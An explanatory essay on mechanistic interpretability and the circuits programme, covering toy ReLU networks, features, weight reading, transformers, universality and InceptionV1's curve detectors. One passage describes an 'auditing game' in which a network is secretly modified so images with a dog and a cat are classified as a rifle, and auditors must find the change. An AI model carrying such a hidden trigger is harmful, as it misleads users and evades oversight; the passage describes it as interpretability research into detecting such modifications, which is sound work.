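# Reverse engineering neural networks by tracing their circuits

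## Neurons, weights and what it means to trace a circuit

A neural network is a computer program that multiplies and adds numbers. Its designers decide how the numbers combine, but a training procedure sets their values, adjusting them gradually to improve the outputs on example data. The trained network may classify photographs or continue a text, but nobody has written down the steps it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internals. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete specification of what the network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm.

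The circuits programme pursues this one neuron at a time. In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain single neurons of an image classifier by the weights that connect them to other neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the work its name and much of its vocabulary. The group mainly studied InceptionV1, a classifier with around 10,000 distinct neurons, and planned to understand each neuron along with its connections. The introduction to their series in the online journal Distill called 10,000 a large number, but one that a group effort could attack.

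To trace a circuit, a researcher starts at a neuron or an output and finds which earlier units raise or lower its value. The researcher then does the same for those units, and so on back to the input pixels or words. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works and where it becomes hard.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The network takes two numbers, x1 and x2, which could be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. It computes:

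- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

A neuron, such as h1, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called the weight of that connection, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Here h1 has a weight of +1 on x1, a weight of −1 on x2 and a bias of zero. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. The nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next.

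Neurons that take their inputs from the same earlier units form a layer. The layer of h1 and h2 is "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule for a layer as g(Wx + b), where x is the list of activations from the layer before, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of biases and g is the nonlinear function. A deep network applies this rule many times. In the small network, W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the hidden layer and the single row (1, 1) for the output.

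The weights show what this network computes without anyone having to run it. The neuron h1 equals x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and zero otherwise, while h2 equals x2 − x1 when x2 is larger and zero otherwise. At most one of them is above zero at a time, so their sum is the distance between the two inputs, |x1 − x2|. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), a theoretical paper, uses the same construction, summing the outputs of ReLU neurons in pairs to build layers of absolute-value units.

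Running the network confirms the reading:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 2 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3), but it comes from a different hidden neuron each time. Tracing back from y on (3, 1) shows that h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes nothing, and that the 2 in h1 comes from +3 through x1 and −1 through x2. On (1, 3), h2 contributes the 2 instead. Someone who traced only (3, 1) would find h1 and could easily conclude that the network subtracts x2 from x1, which is wrong for half of all inputs.

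A trace explains a network's behaviour on one input, while an interpretation of the weights has to hold for every input. Recent papers still draw this distinction. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts attribution graphs, which map the causes of a model's behaviour on one example, with a global analysis that would let researchers reason about the model more broadly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes the field's ambitious hope as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that does not depend on context.

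### What a list of important inputs leaves out

Much of the work on explaining neural networks aims only to find which parts of the input mattered. A saliency map, for instance, colours each pixel of a photograph by how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) class such methods as input attribution and object that they do not show how the model represents the pixels and uses them across its layers.

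The small network illustrates the objection. At (3, 1), a slight increase in x1 raises y by the same amount, and an equal increase in x2 lowers y by that amount. At (1, 3), the signs swap. A map of strengths would correctly mark both pixels as equally important in both cases, but it would not show that there are two separate routes.

A second network has three hidden neurons: k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), k2 = ReLU(x1) and k3 = ReLU(x2). Its output is 2·k1 − k2 + k3, which gives 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 on (3, 1) and 0 − 1 + 3 = 2 on (1, 3). Because brightness values are never negative, its outputs and saliency maps match the original network's for any pair of them. But it has no mirrored pair of neurons. Instead, it computes x2 − x1 and corrects the sign whenever x1 is larger. Removing a neuron reveals the difference: on (3, 1), the original network outputs 0 without h1, while the second outputs −2 without k1,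 even though a distance can't be negative.

Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models. Two systems may behave identically on a test even though one relies on sound features and the other on a brittle shortcut. They do not dismiss attribution, which is fast and useful for debugging. But attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's own parameters, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain the model. Tracing the mechanism takes far more computation and researcher time than attribution.

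### Features, convolutions and the definition of a circuit

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. In the example, h1 represents whether the left pixel is brighter and by how much, and y represents how much the two pixels differ. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number for each input, and hold that features correspond to directions. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, formed by adding or subtracting a fixed multiple of each neuron's activation.

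A single neuron is the simplest direction, but another direction may be more informative. Adding h1 and h2 gives the size of the difference between the pixels. Subtracting h2 from h1 gives the signed difference, 2 on (3, 1) and −2 on (1, 3), which neither neuron gives alone. Real networks can also store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Researchers have never quite agreed on what a feature is. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and warns against committing to any of them too early. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect what the model does with it. The causal requirement matters most for tracing, because a pattern that merely accompanies a concept would have no downstream effect to trace.

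Image networks also use convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image. Suppose the small network runs on each neighbouring pair of pixels in a row, using the same six weights each time, however long the row is. If the pixels have brightness values 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, then h1 is 0, 0, 0, 2, h2 is 0, 2, 0, 0, and y is 0, 2, 0, 2. So h2 fires at the left edge of the bright patch, h1 at the right edge, and y at both.

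InceptionV1 does this in two dimensions. A connection between two of its neurons may be a 5×5 grid of weights, with the earlier neuron exciting the later one when it fires in some positions and inhibiting it in others. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two such layers as a four-dimensional array indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron.

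The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons or directions. An edge joins each pair of nodes in adjacent layers and carries the weight between them, or a grid of weights if the layer is convolutional. If the nodes are directions, the weight is calculated from the weights of the neurons that make them up. In the example, raising h1 and lowering h2 by the same amount leaves y unchanged, so the direction h1 − h2 has a weight of zero to the output.

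The whole example network is a circuit with five nodes and six edges. The fragment made of x1, x2 and h1, which detects only right-hand edges of bright patches, is also a circuit. The definition doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete or that it matters. The researcher chooses the subgraph and then has to show that it accounts for the behaviour in question. The definition has also loosened since 2020. Barez and colleagues allow a node to be an entire component of a language model, and an edge to be any flow of information between nodes. A circuit in this looser sense can leave the inner workings of a component unexplained instead of describing them down to individual weights, as a circuit in the 2020 sense does.

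### Why the weights do not simply multiply

If a network's layers have no nonlinear function, multiplying their weights together gives the exact influence of each input on the output in a single step, without tracing. This works because two linear steps in a row amount to one linear step.

Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products fails completely in the example. The route from x1 to y through h1 has weights +1 and +1, with product +1, and the route through h2 has weights −1 and +1, with product −1. These products sum to zero, as do those for the two routes from x2. In matrix form, the output row (1, 1) times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives (0, 0). This result implies that neither input affects the output, even though the two inputs entirely determine the output.

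Multiplying the weight tables ignores the ReLUs. When x1 is larger, h2 is off, so the inputs affect y only through h1, and the true weights from the inputs to y are (1, −1). When x2 is larger, they are (−1, 1). The product adds these two cases together, although they never occur at the same time.

The same problem arises in trained networks. Voss and colleagues often multiplied the weights of adjacent layers, ignoring the nonlinear functions, and called the results expanded weights. These could be very useful. For example, they showed clearly that a neuron that detects black-and-white centres responds to an absence of colour in the middle of its field. But InceptionV1 also has boundary detectors, which fire where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Neurons two layers back that respond to fine texture excite a boundary detector in one arrangement and inhibit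 it in the other. These two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so a strong connection seems to be absent. Voss and colleagues suggest looking at the gradient on a particular example, or at the largest gradient achievable between the two neurons. Either method would also work for the small network, but would mean going back to separate cases.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Montúfar and colleagues point out that each linear piece of a ReLU network corresponds to a pattern of neurons that are on or off, so N hidden neurons allow at most 2^N pieces. The example could have up to four pieces but has only two, because h1 and h2 are never both on, and they are both off only where x1 equals x2. Twenty neurons allow up to about a million pieces, and a hundred allow up to about 10^30. A trained network may use only a small fraction of these, but depth makes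 each case harder to state. In the first hidden layer, a neuron fires when a simple comparison of inputs is true, such as "x1 is larger than x2". In the next layer, whether a neuron fires depends on which neurons fired below it, so the conditions nest.

For a single input, the pattern is fixed, so a researcher can follow it from layer to layer. An explanation that covers every input has to be shorter than a list of all the cases, and researchers who trace circuits are betting that meaningful features make this possible. A more drastic option is to change the architecture. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* examines layers without a ReLU-like step, because that step makes computations hard to trace.

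### A sketch of a transformer

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have a different layout, called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form suited to tracing. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every later layer reads from this sum and adds its result to it.

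Layers come in pairs: an attention layer, then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, which are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, in shares that add up to one, and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the residual stream. The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It contains the neurons and has the same structure as the example: a table of weights, a nonlinear function, and another table of weights. If x1 and x2 were two directions in the residual stream, a pair of MLP neurons could serve as h1 and h2 and add |x1 − x2| back to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the sum into a score for every token that could come next.

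Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's final value is the embedding plus all of those outputs. A researcher can therefore split the score of one predicted token into contributions, just as y splits into h1 and h2. A researcher can also multiply the weights one component uses to write to the stream by the weights a later component uses to read from it, because only addition happens in between, apart from a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues fold into the neighbouring weights. They call the products virtual weights. The multiplication can't continue through the next MLP neuron, where the nonlinear function brings back the problem of the two cancelling routes, or through the next attention head, whose shares change with the text.

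The residual stream also changes which units are directly connected. In the 2020 glossary, edges join only adjacent layers. In a transformer, each layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the stream, so the last of GPT-3's 96 layers is directly connected to the first.

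## The three claims of 2020 and the case that the work is tractable

When Olah began trying to read neurons from their weights in 2018, few people expected it to work. Dario Amodei, a colleague of Olah's and now head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held neural networks to be inscrutable black boxes. Olah built tools for the job, and others at OpenAI joined him. Gabriel Goh worked out the mechanisms of several neurons, Nick Cammarata traced larger and deeper circuits, and Ludwig Schubert made a detailed study of a type of neuron nobody had predicted, the high-low frequency detector. Olah presented the ideas in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualisation and AI, and the group published *Zoom In* in March 2020. The essay makes three claims:

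1. Features are the basic unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights join features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them in a strong form. They had in mind Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The group meant its own claims partly as advice on how to study networks.

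The first claim was controversial. Some researchers assumed that meaningful neurons exist, while others argued that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, or to patterns that people can't perceive. After thousands of hours of looking at neurons, Olah and colleagues thought the typical neuron was understandable, though often not at first sight. They admitted exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

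Even if all three claims hold, the work might still take too long. At an hour per neuron, the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 would take one person about five years of full-time work, and there are far more connections than neurons. There are several separate arguments that the work is tractable, some in *Zoom In* and some in what Olah said between 2019 and 2021.

### Reading a weight between two known features

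A researcher can interpret the weight between two neurons only if they know what both neurons detect. For example, one neuron in the middle of the network detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. A positive weight from a wheel detector at the bottom of that field means that wheels there count as evidence for a car. Olah and colleagues had expected a mess and were surprised at how orderly such weights were.

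The reading depends on accurate labels for the two neurons. To find a label, researchers often use feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* (2021), by a medical imaging researcher who admired the circuits work, raises two doubts about this method. The optimised image shows what produces the strongest response, but something quite different might produce a weak one. And random mixtures of a layer's neurons give images that look about as meaningful as those for single neurons, so a convincing image doesn't prove that the researcher has found a unit the network uses. The paper tentatively suggests analysing activations together with the next layer's weights. Researchers can then check their labels against their reading of the weights, although a mistake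 in one can also make a mistake in the other look right.

The same author had worried that the pictures looked meaningful because of the method used to make them. Optimising an image without constraints tends to produce what looks like noise, so researchers add constraints. Olah explained by email that the circuits series required only that an image keep its effect when padded, jittered, scaled or rotated, with an occasional penalty on very fine patterns to improve appearance. This mostly satisfied the author, but there was still evidence that classifiers use "non-robust" features, patterns so slight that small changes to the image destroy them. The author knew of nobody who had visualised one. If a weight connects two such features, knowing its value explains very little.

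The argument also fails for neurons with several unrelated meanings, because a single weight then has several roles. Even the well-studied curve detectors have many small incoming weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

### Predictions that an edit can refute

Olah and colleagues thought it very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. Claims about a subgraph of a few neurons can be exact, and if the subgraph is small enough, they can be checked mathematically. As a test, they proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

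The two-neuron network from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose someone changes h2's output weight from +1 to −1. A researcher who has read all the weights predicts that the network will now compute the signed difference x1 − x2, which is still 2 on (3, 1) but −2 on (1, 3). A researcher who has traced only (3, 1), where h2 is 0, might think h2 is unused and predict no change. Running the changed network on (1, 3) would show which prediction is right.

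Olah's team also turned this kind of test into a contest. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a summary based on long exchanges with Olah, describes an "auditing game". One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the modification using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. In a review of the post about a year later, Daniel Filan asked how successful the auditors had been.

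Olah and colleagues acknowledged that this rigour limits the scope of the findings, because a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model. An edit can refute the claim that a neuron detects curves, but it is much harder to test the claim that the neuron detects nothing else. The group conceded that its evidence did not fully exclude a rare second cause of firing.

The medical-imaging researcher wanted a tougher standard, under which people who have studied a network with these tools must predict its behaviour on new inputs better than people who haven't. The inputs might include ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit. The same post cites a cautionary result from Hase and colleagues (2020), who tested four explanation methods on 32 students. Only one method, on one of two tasks, clearly improved the students' predictions,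 and the students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. None of the four methods traced circuits, but researchers who trace circuits also have to judge whether their explanations are good.

### Families and motifs

Many neurons in InceptionV1 belong to families whose members detect the same thing at different angles. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both form such families, and the weights of the curve detectors rotate with the angle. Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance, and it can save a lot of work. Suppose eight early detectors, spaced 45 degrees apart, feed eight later ones through 64 grids of weights. If each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, apart from an overall rotation, eight grids describe all 64.

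Equivariance is an example of a circuit motif, a term from systems biology for a pattern that recurs across many networks. Another is "unioning over cases". InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers, and then forms neurons that respond to either. In the small network's simpler version, h1 and h2 each respond to one case without inhibiting each other, and y responds to either. Goh had found the first motif, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialised. Olah and colleagues suspected that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

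How much work a motif saves depends on the network. Curves occur at every angle, but cars are rarely upside down, so there is little reason to expect a full set of rotated car detectors. A motif also gives only an outline, so researchers still have to find the neurons that fill each role and check that their weights follow the pattern.

### Universality, from AlexNet to the mouse

If the same features and circuits form everywhere, researchers can reuse what they learn from one network on the next. In the strongest version of this claim, Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features. If universality is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. That would make the programme less valuable, but only the failure of one of the first two claims would be fatal to it.

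Researchers already agreed that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle. For later layers, Olah and colleagues described their evidence of shared features as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different designs. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on the Places365 image set instead of the usual ImageNet.

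Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but such neurons don't necessarily detect the same thing. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would fire on many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to identify a feature properly in each model and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours, which they had not yet done themselves.

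By 2021 Olah sounded more confident. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that the same circuits form, with the same weights joining the same neurons, even when the architecture and training data differ. But he also said that in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, the early layers looked familiar while neurons near the end were unlike anything the group had seen. One of these neurons responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the names of yellow things, such as "lemon". So findings about early vision may transfer well between models, but findings about the layers closest to the output may not.

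Olah compared such neurons to neurons in people that respond to both a celebrity's face and her name. Neuroscientists had found the human neurons first. *Zoom In* had proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers would discover a feature unknown to biologists in an artificial network, and biologists would then find it in a brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. These fire when one side of their field contains fine detail and the other coarse detail, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

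Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded neurons in the first cortical area for vision while awake mice viewed 5,100 natural images, and they trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They used this model to design 20 images for each neuron, as different from each other as possible but all meant to excite it strongly, and showed them to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

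Many of the neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part preferred a fixed pattern, while the other responded to any crop from a particular texture. In about 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail. The team then took photographs of birds, replaced both bird and background with striped gratings, and searched for the crop that each neuron preferred. For 99.1% of the neurons, that crop contained an object boundary. The two sides of the boundary differed only in how fine the stripes were for 39.2% of neurons, only in the stripes' angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated cells of the classic types mostly preferred a single uniform grating. Ding and colleagues concluded that the mouse neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks.

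This is good evidence for universality, but not a confirmed prediction. The team ran the grating test only in the model, which is a convolutional network, the kind of system in which these detectors were first found. They did check the two-part structure in live mice. Images built from a fixed part and a texture part drove the neurons at 86% of the level of the original designed images, compared with 31% for images built from texture alone. The comparison was also not blind, because co-author Sophia Sanborn had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's group before *Zoom In* appeared.

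The universality claim also covers circuits, for which the mouse evidence is weaker. Ding and colleagues had wiring data for 706 connected pairs of neurons, but these involved only 19 sending neurons. Receiving neurons tolerated more variation in the image than sending neurons, and the increase was slightly larger than in nearby unconnected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on the team's index). This suggests a hierarchy in which tolerance builds up from cell to cell, but it doesn't show that a mouse assembles its boundary detectors from the same parts as InceptionV1.

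### From circuits to the behaviour of a model

The most ambitious argument in *Zoom In* is that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about its circuits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. Hubinger's summary attributes to Olah the idea of a reverse compiler that would turn a network into readable code. The code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network, and people could produce it by inspecting every neuron if they had to.

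Olah called Hubinger's post "pretty accurate". In the comments on it, Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, and Goh answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting final accuracy. Researchers could round weights and delete those that made no difference to accuracy, but an approximation of the network would not be enough.

Goh's standard is demanding, but it relies on accuracy, which is an average. A weight that matters on one image in a million barely affects accuracy, so a replacement could pass the test and still lack some rare behaviour. This gap is serious given the purpose of the work. In *Interpretability*, written for a funder's 2021 call for proposals, Olah hoped that reverse engineering would let auditors catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. If a group rebuilt a network from only the 95% of its weights that they understood,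 a large drop in performance would show that the explanation had missed something important, but a small drop would not show what the other 5% do on unusual inputs.

### How the labour grows with size

Doubling the width of two neighbouring layers doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of connections between them. If each connection took the same effort to understand, large networks would soon take too much work to interpret. In 2019, Olah suggested that better networks may be easier to understand. According to Hubinger, Olah thought the simplest models, such as linear regression, were easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones were hard because they lacked the capacity for proper concepts and used confused ones instead. Beyond that point, concepts became clearer again. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Olah expected concepts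 to keep getting clearer until roughly human-level performance, then to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

Filan found the evidence weak. He pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover from the neurons. People understand their own concepts, for example, but neuroscientists struggle to find them in the wiring and chemistry of the brain. The circuits series had begun to appear by then, but Filan noted that it involved inspecting all the weights and neurons by hand, and he did not expect that to scale.

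Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that this was a very reasonable concern and the main downside of circuits. The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He suggested that a motif such as equivariance can sometimes simplify the work tenfold, which would leave a factor of at least 200,000. He hoped to close the rest partly through larger models being clearer and partly through a lot of human labour, if the stakes were high enough. Researchers might also use circuits as a foundation for studying larger structures, much as biologists study tissues as well as cells. In 2021 nobody had yet shown that any of these approaches worked on a large language model.

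### Early objections

The circuits work drew little follow-up from academic researchers at first, even though the code was public. The medical-imaging researcher guessed that the work was too slow and difficult, and that "stories involving pictures" without impressive mathematics looked unrigorous. Olah and colleagues had expected the criticism that their research was too qualitative. They replied that the discovery of cells was qualitative too, and that microscopes had been neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings showed what they could do. The comparison shows that qualitative work can found a science, but not that this work will. The study of cells also produced Schwann's mistaken theory that cells form like crystals.

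Olah and Jermyn later gave a fuller defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. A number is only useful if it tracks the property that researchers care about, and in a young field they often can't tell whether it does. In one of their own projects, the summary statistics looked promising until they inspected the features and found that the statistics were misleading. They prefer to rely on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the method. They give the weights between curve detectors as an example. They also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and that people could still argue over what those weights mean. Predicting the effect of an edit to the network is one way to settle such an argument.

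Another objection concerned residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running total. Some are extremely deep and seem to change the data gradually instead of in steps that a person could follow. *Zoom In* partly answers this by showing both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50, a residual network. But these are low-level features, so they are little evidence that the later layers work in steps a person could follow. The question became more pressing with transformers, which keep the same kind of running total.

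A more general doubt is whether a trained network must have a readable explanation. Cryptographers design hash functions, which scramble data into short codes, so that nobody can find a useful shortcut through the computation. A network trained on images, by contrast, learns from pictures of things like edges, wheels and dogs, and has to pick up some of that structure to do well. Readable features are therefore plausible, but the network may not store them in a form people can recover.

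Brain research is a discouraging precedent, since decades of work have only begun to explain how brains compute. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed reasons why his own job was much easier than a neuroscientist's. The first was that he could record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as he liked. By contrast, in the mouse study, Ding and colleagues had so little time with each animal that they trained an artificial network to stand in for its neurons and did most of their searching there. Researchers studying InceptionV1 can test its neurons freely from the start, but they still have to work out what each one detects.

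## Tracing a vision network's neurons back to the pixels, 2018 to 2021

According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, InceptionV1 became known for winning the classification task in the 2014 challenge based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah's group began with the network's first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b) because a circuit there has only a few steps between a neuron and the pixels. They studied ten curve detectors in mixed3b most closely.

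### From edge filters to curve detectors

The neurons of conv2d0 take the pixels as their inputs. Most detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge at a particular angle. The edge detectors are Gabor filters, and each responds to an edge only in certain positions within its small field. They usually come in pairs with opposite weights, so that one responds to an edge in positions where the other does not.

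In conv2d1, some neurons add up Gabor filters that share an angle, including these opposite pairs. They therefore respond to an edge whichever side is darker, even if its position shifts slightly. The convolution in this layer is 1×1, so each connection is a single number.

The next layer, conv2d2, combines its inputs over 3×3 grids, which lets it assemble shapes. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines. Others detect corners or very small curves, which they build from short edges at gradually changing angles. In mixed3a, line detectors from conv2d2 combine into larger "early" curve detectors. These still fire weakly for a curve rotated by 180 degrees, a flaw the group called an echo.

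The full curve detectors in mixed3b combine early curves and lines, and they have no echoes. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at its own preferred angle. They fire slightly more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or if short lines meet the curve at right angles. The group called this second preference "combing" and considered several explanations, such as the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but didn't settle on one.

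### Reading a grid of weights

The connection from an early curve detector to a full one is a 5×5 grid of weights. The following grid uses invented numbers for two neurons that both detect the top of an arch:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | +2 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Row 3 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
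| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arch. If the image contains an arch in exactly this place, the early detector fires with strength 1 at each of the five positions along it, and the contributions add up to 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. A flat line along row 2 might make the early detector fire at half strength in all five columns, which gives 2.5. With a bias of −3, the full detector would fire at 8 for the arch and stay at zero for the line. If the arch moves down by one row, the sum is −1 and this copy of the neuron outputs zero, but the copy one step lower fires because a convolution applies the same grid of weights everywhere.

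Olah and colleagues found positive weights along the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights, for every pair of early and full curve detectors with similar angles. At each point along the curve, the full detector therefore responds to a short piece of curve that touches the longer one there, which the group called a tangent curve. If the two detectors' angles differ slightly, the weights are stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. An early detector for the opposite angle has negative weights along the curve, which may be how mixed3b removes the echoes. This whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next.

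The published grids are approximate. The curve detectors belong to a branch of the layer that uses a 1×1 convolution to reduce the previous layer's output to a small number of neurons, then applies the 5×5 convolution. The group multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one grid for each pair of neurons. They acknowledged in a note to *Zoom In* that this ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions.

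Suppose a neuron in the bottleneck computes ReLU(a1 − a2) and has a weight of +2 to the curve detector. The shortcut ignores the ReLU and multiplies the weights, giving +2 for a1 and −2 for a2. If a1 is 3 and a2 is 1, the shortcut and the real network both give a contribution of 4. If a1 is 1 and a2 is 3, the shortcut gives −4, but the real contribution is 0. A grid can therefore show inhibition that doesn't happen on a particular image. The group accepted this because a bottleneck compresses so much information into so few neurons that they often respond to several unrelated things. *Visualizing Weights* explains that it can be more helpful to skip the bottleneck and relate the detector to the wider layer behind it.

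### The evidence that these neurons detect curves

Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for their label, and meant them as a toolkit for testing other labels too:

1. Optimising an image to make one of the neurons fire produces a curve. Every change to the image is there because it raised the activation, so the curve is a cause of the firing and not just something that accompanies it.
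2. The ImageNet photographs that make a neuron fire strongly contain curves at its preferred angle. Photographs that make it fire moderately contain flatter curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. The neurons respond as expected to curves that the researchers drew with varying angles, radii and backgrounds, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one curve detector, its activation fades and the detector for the next angle starts to fire.
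5. The incoming weights form a method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals, and their weights use the curves in the right places.
7. Researchers can set the weights by hand, following their understanding of the method, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

Optimising an image to excite a neuron generally shows only what excites it most strongly, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged in *Feature Visualization* (2017). For the curve detectors, the group ran the optimisation with an added reward for varied images and still got curves every time. This makes it unlikely that anything other than curves excites these neurons strongly, but it doesn't show what excites them weakly.

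Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one of the ten neurons, number 379, without seeing how strongly it had fired on them. He grouped them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing angle. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and strong firing reliably indicated a curve. But the neuron fires on only about 11% of its inputs, usually weakly, and he had not labelled many of the images that made it fire weakly as curves. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output.

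The group thought labelling errors explained part of the remainder. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. When the group used the neuron's weights to highlight the parts of an image that had made it fire, many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain subtle curves. This explanation is plausible but a little circular, because it relies on the neuron's own weights to decide whether there was a curve.

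The drawn curves were easier to interpret because the researchers knew what each image contained. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so describing a neuron as a detector of curves at one angle leaves out some of what it computes. The drawings also showed that the ten neurons covered the range of angles unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers thought other neurons partly filled these gaps by responding to curves at two very different angles.

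### A copy written by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues carried out the seventh test in full in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Olah wrote the first version of the artificial circuit, and Cammarata extended it. Olah's slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe it as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. The researchers chose the weights without copying the trained ones.

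The method combines edge filters into rough lines, rough lines into lines and early curves, and these into full curves. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from earlier shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. Because of equivariance, a program can generate the weights for one angle and rotate them for the others.

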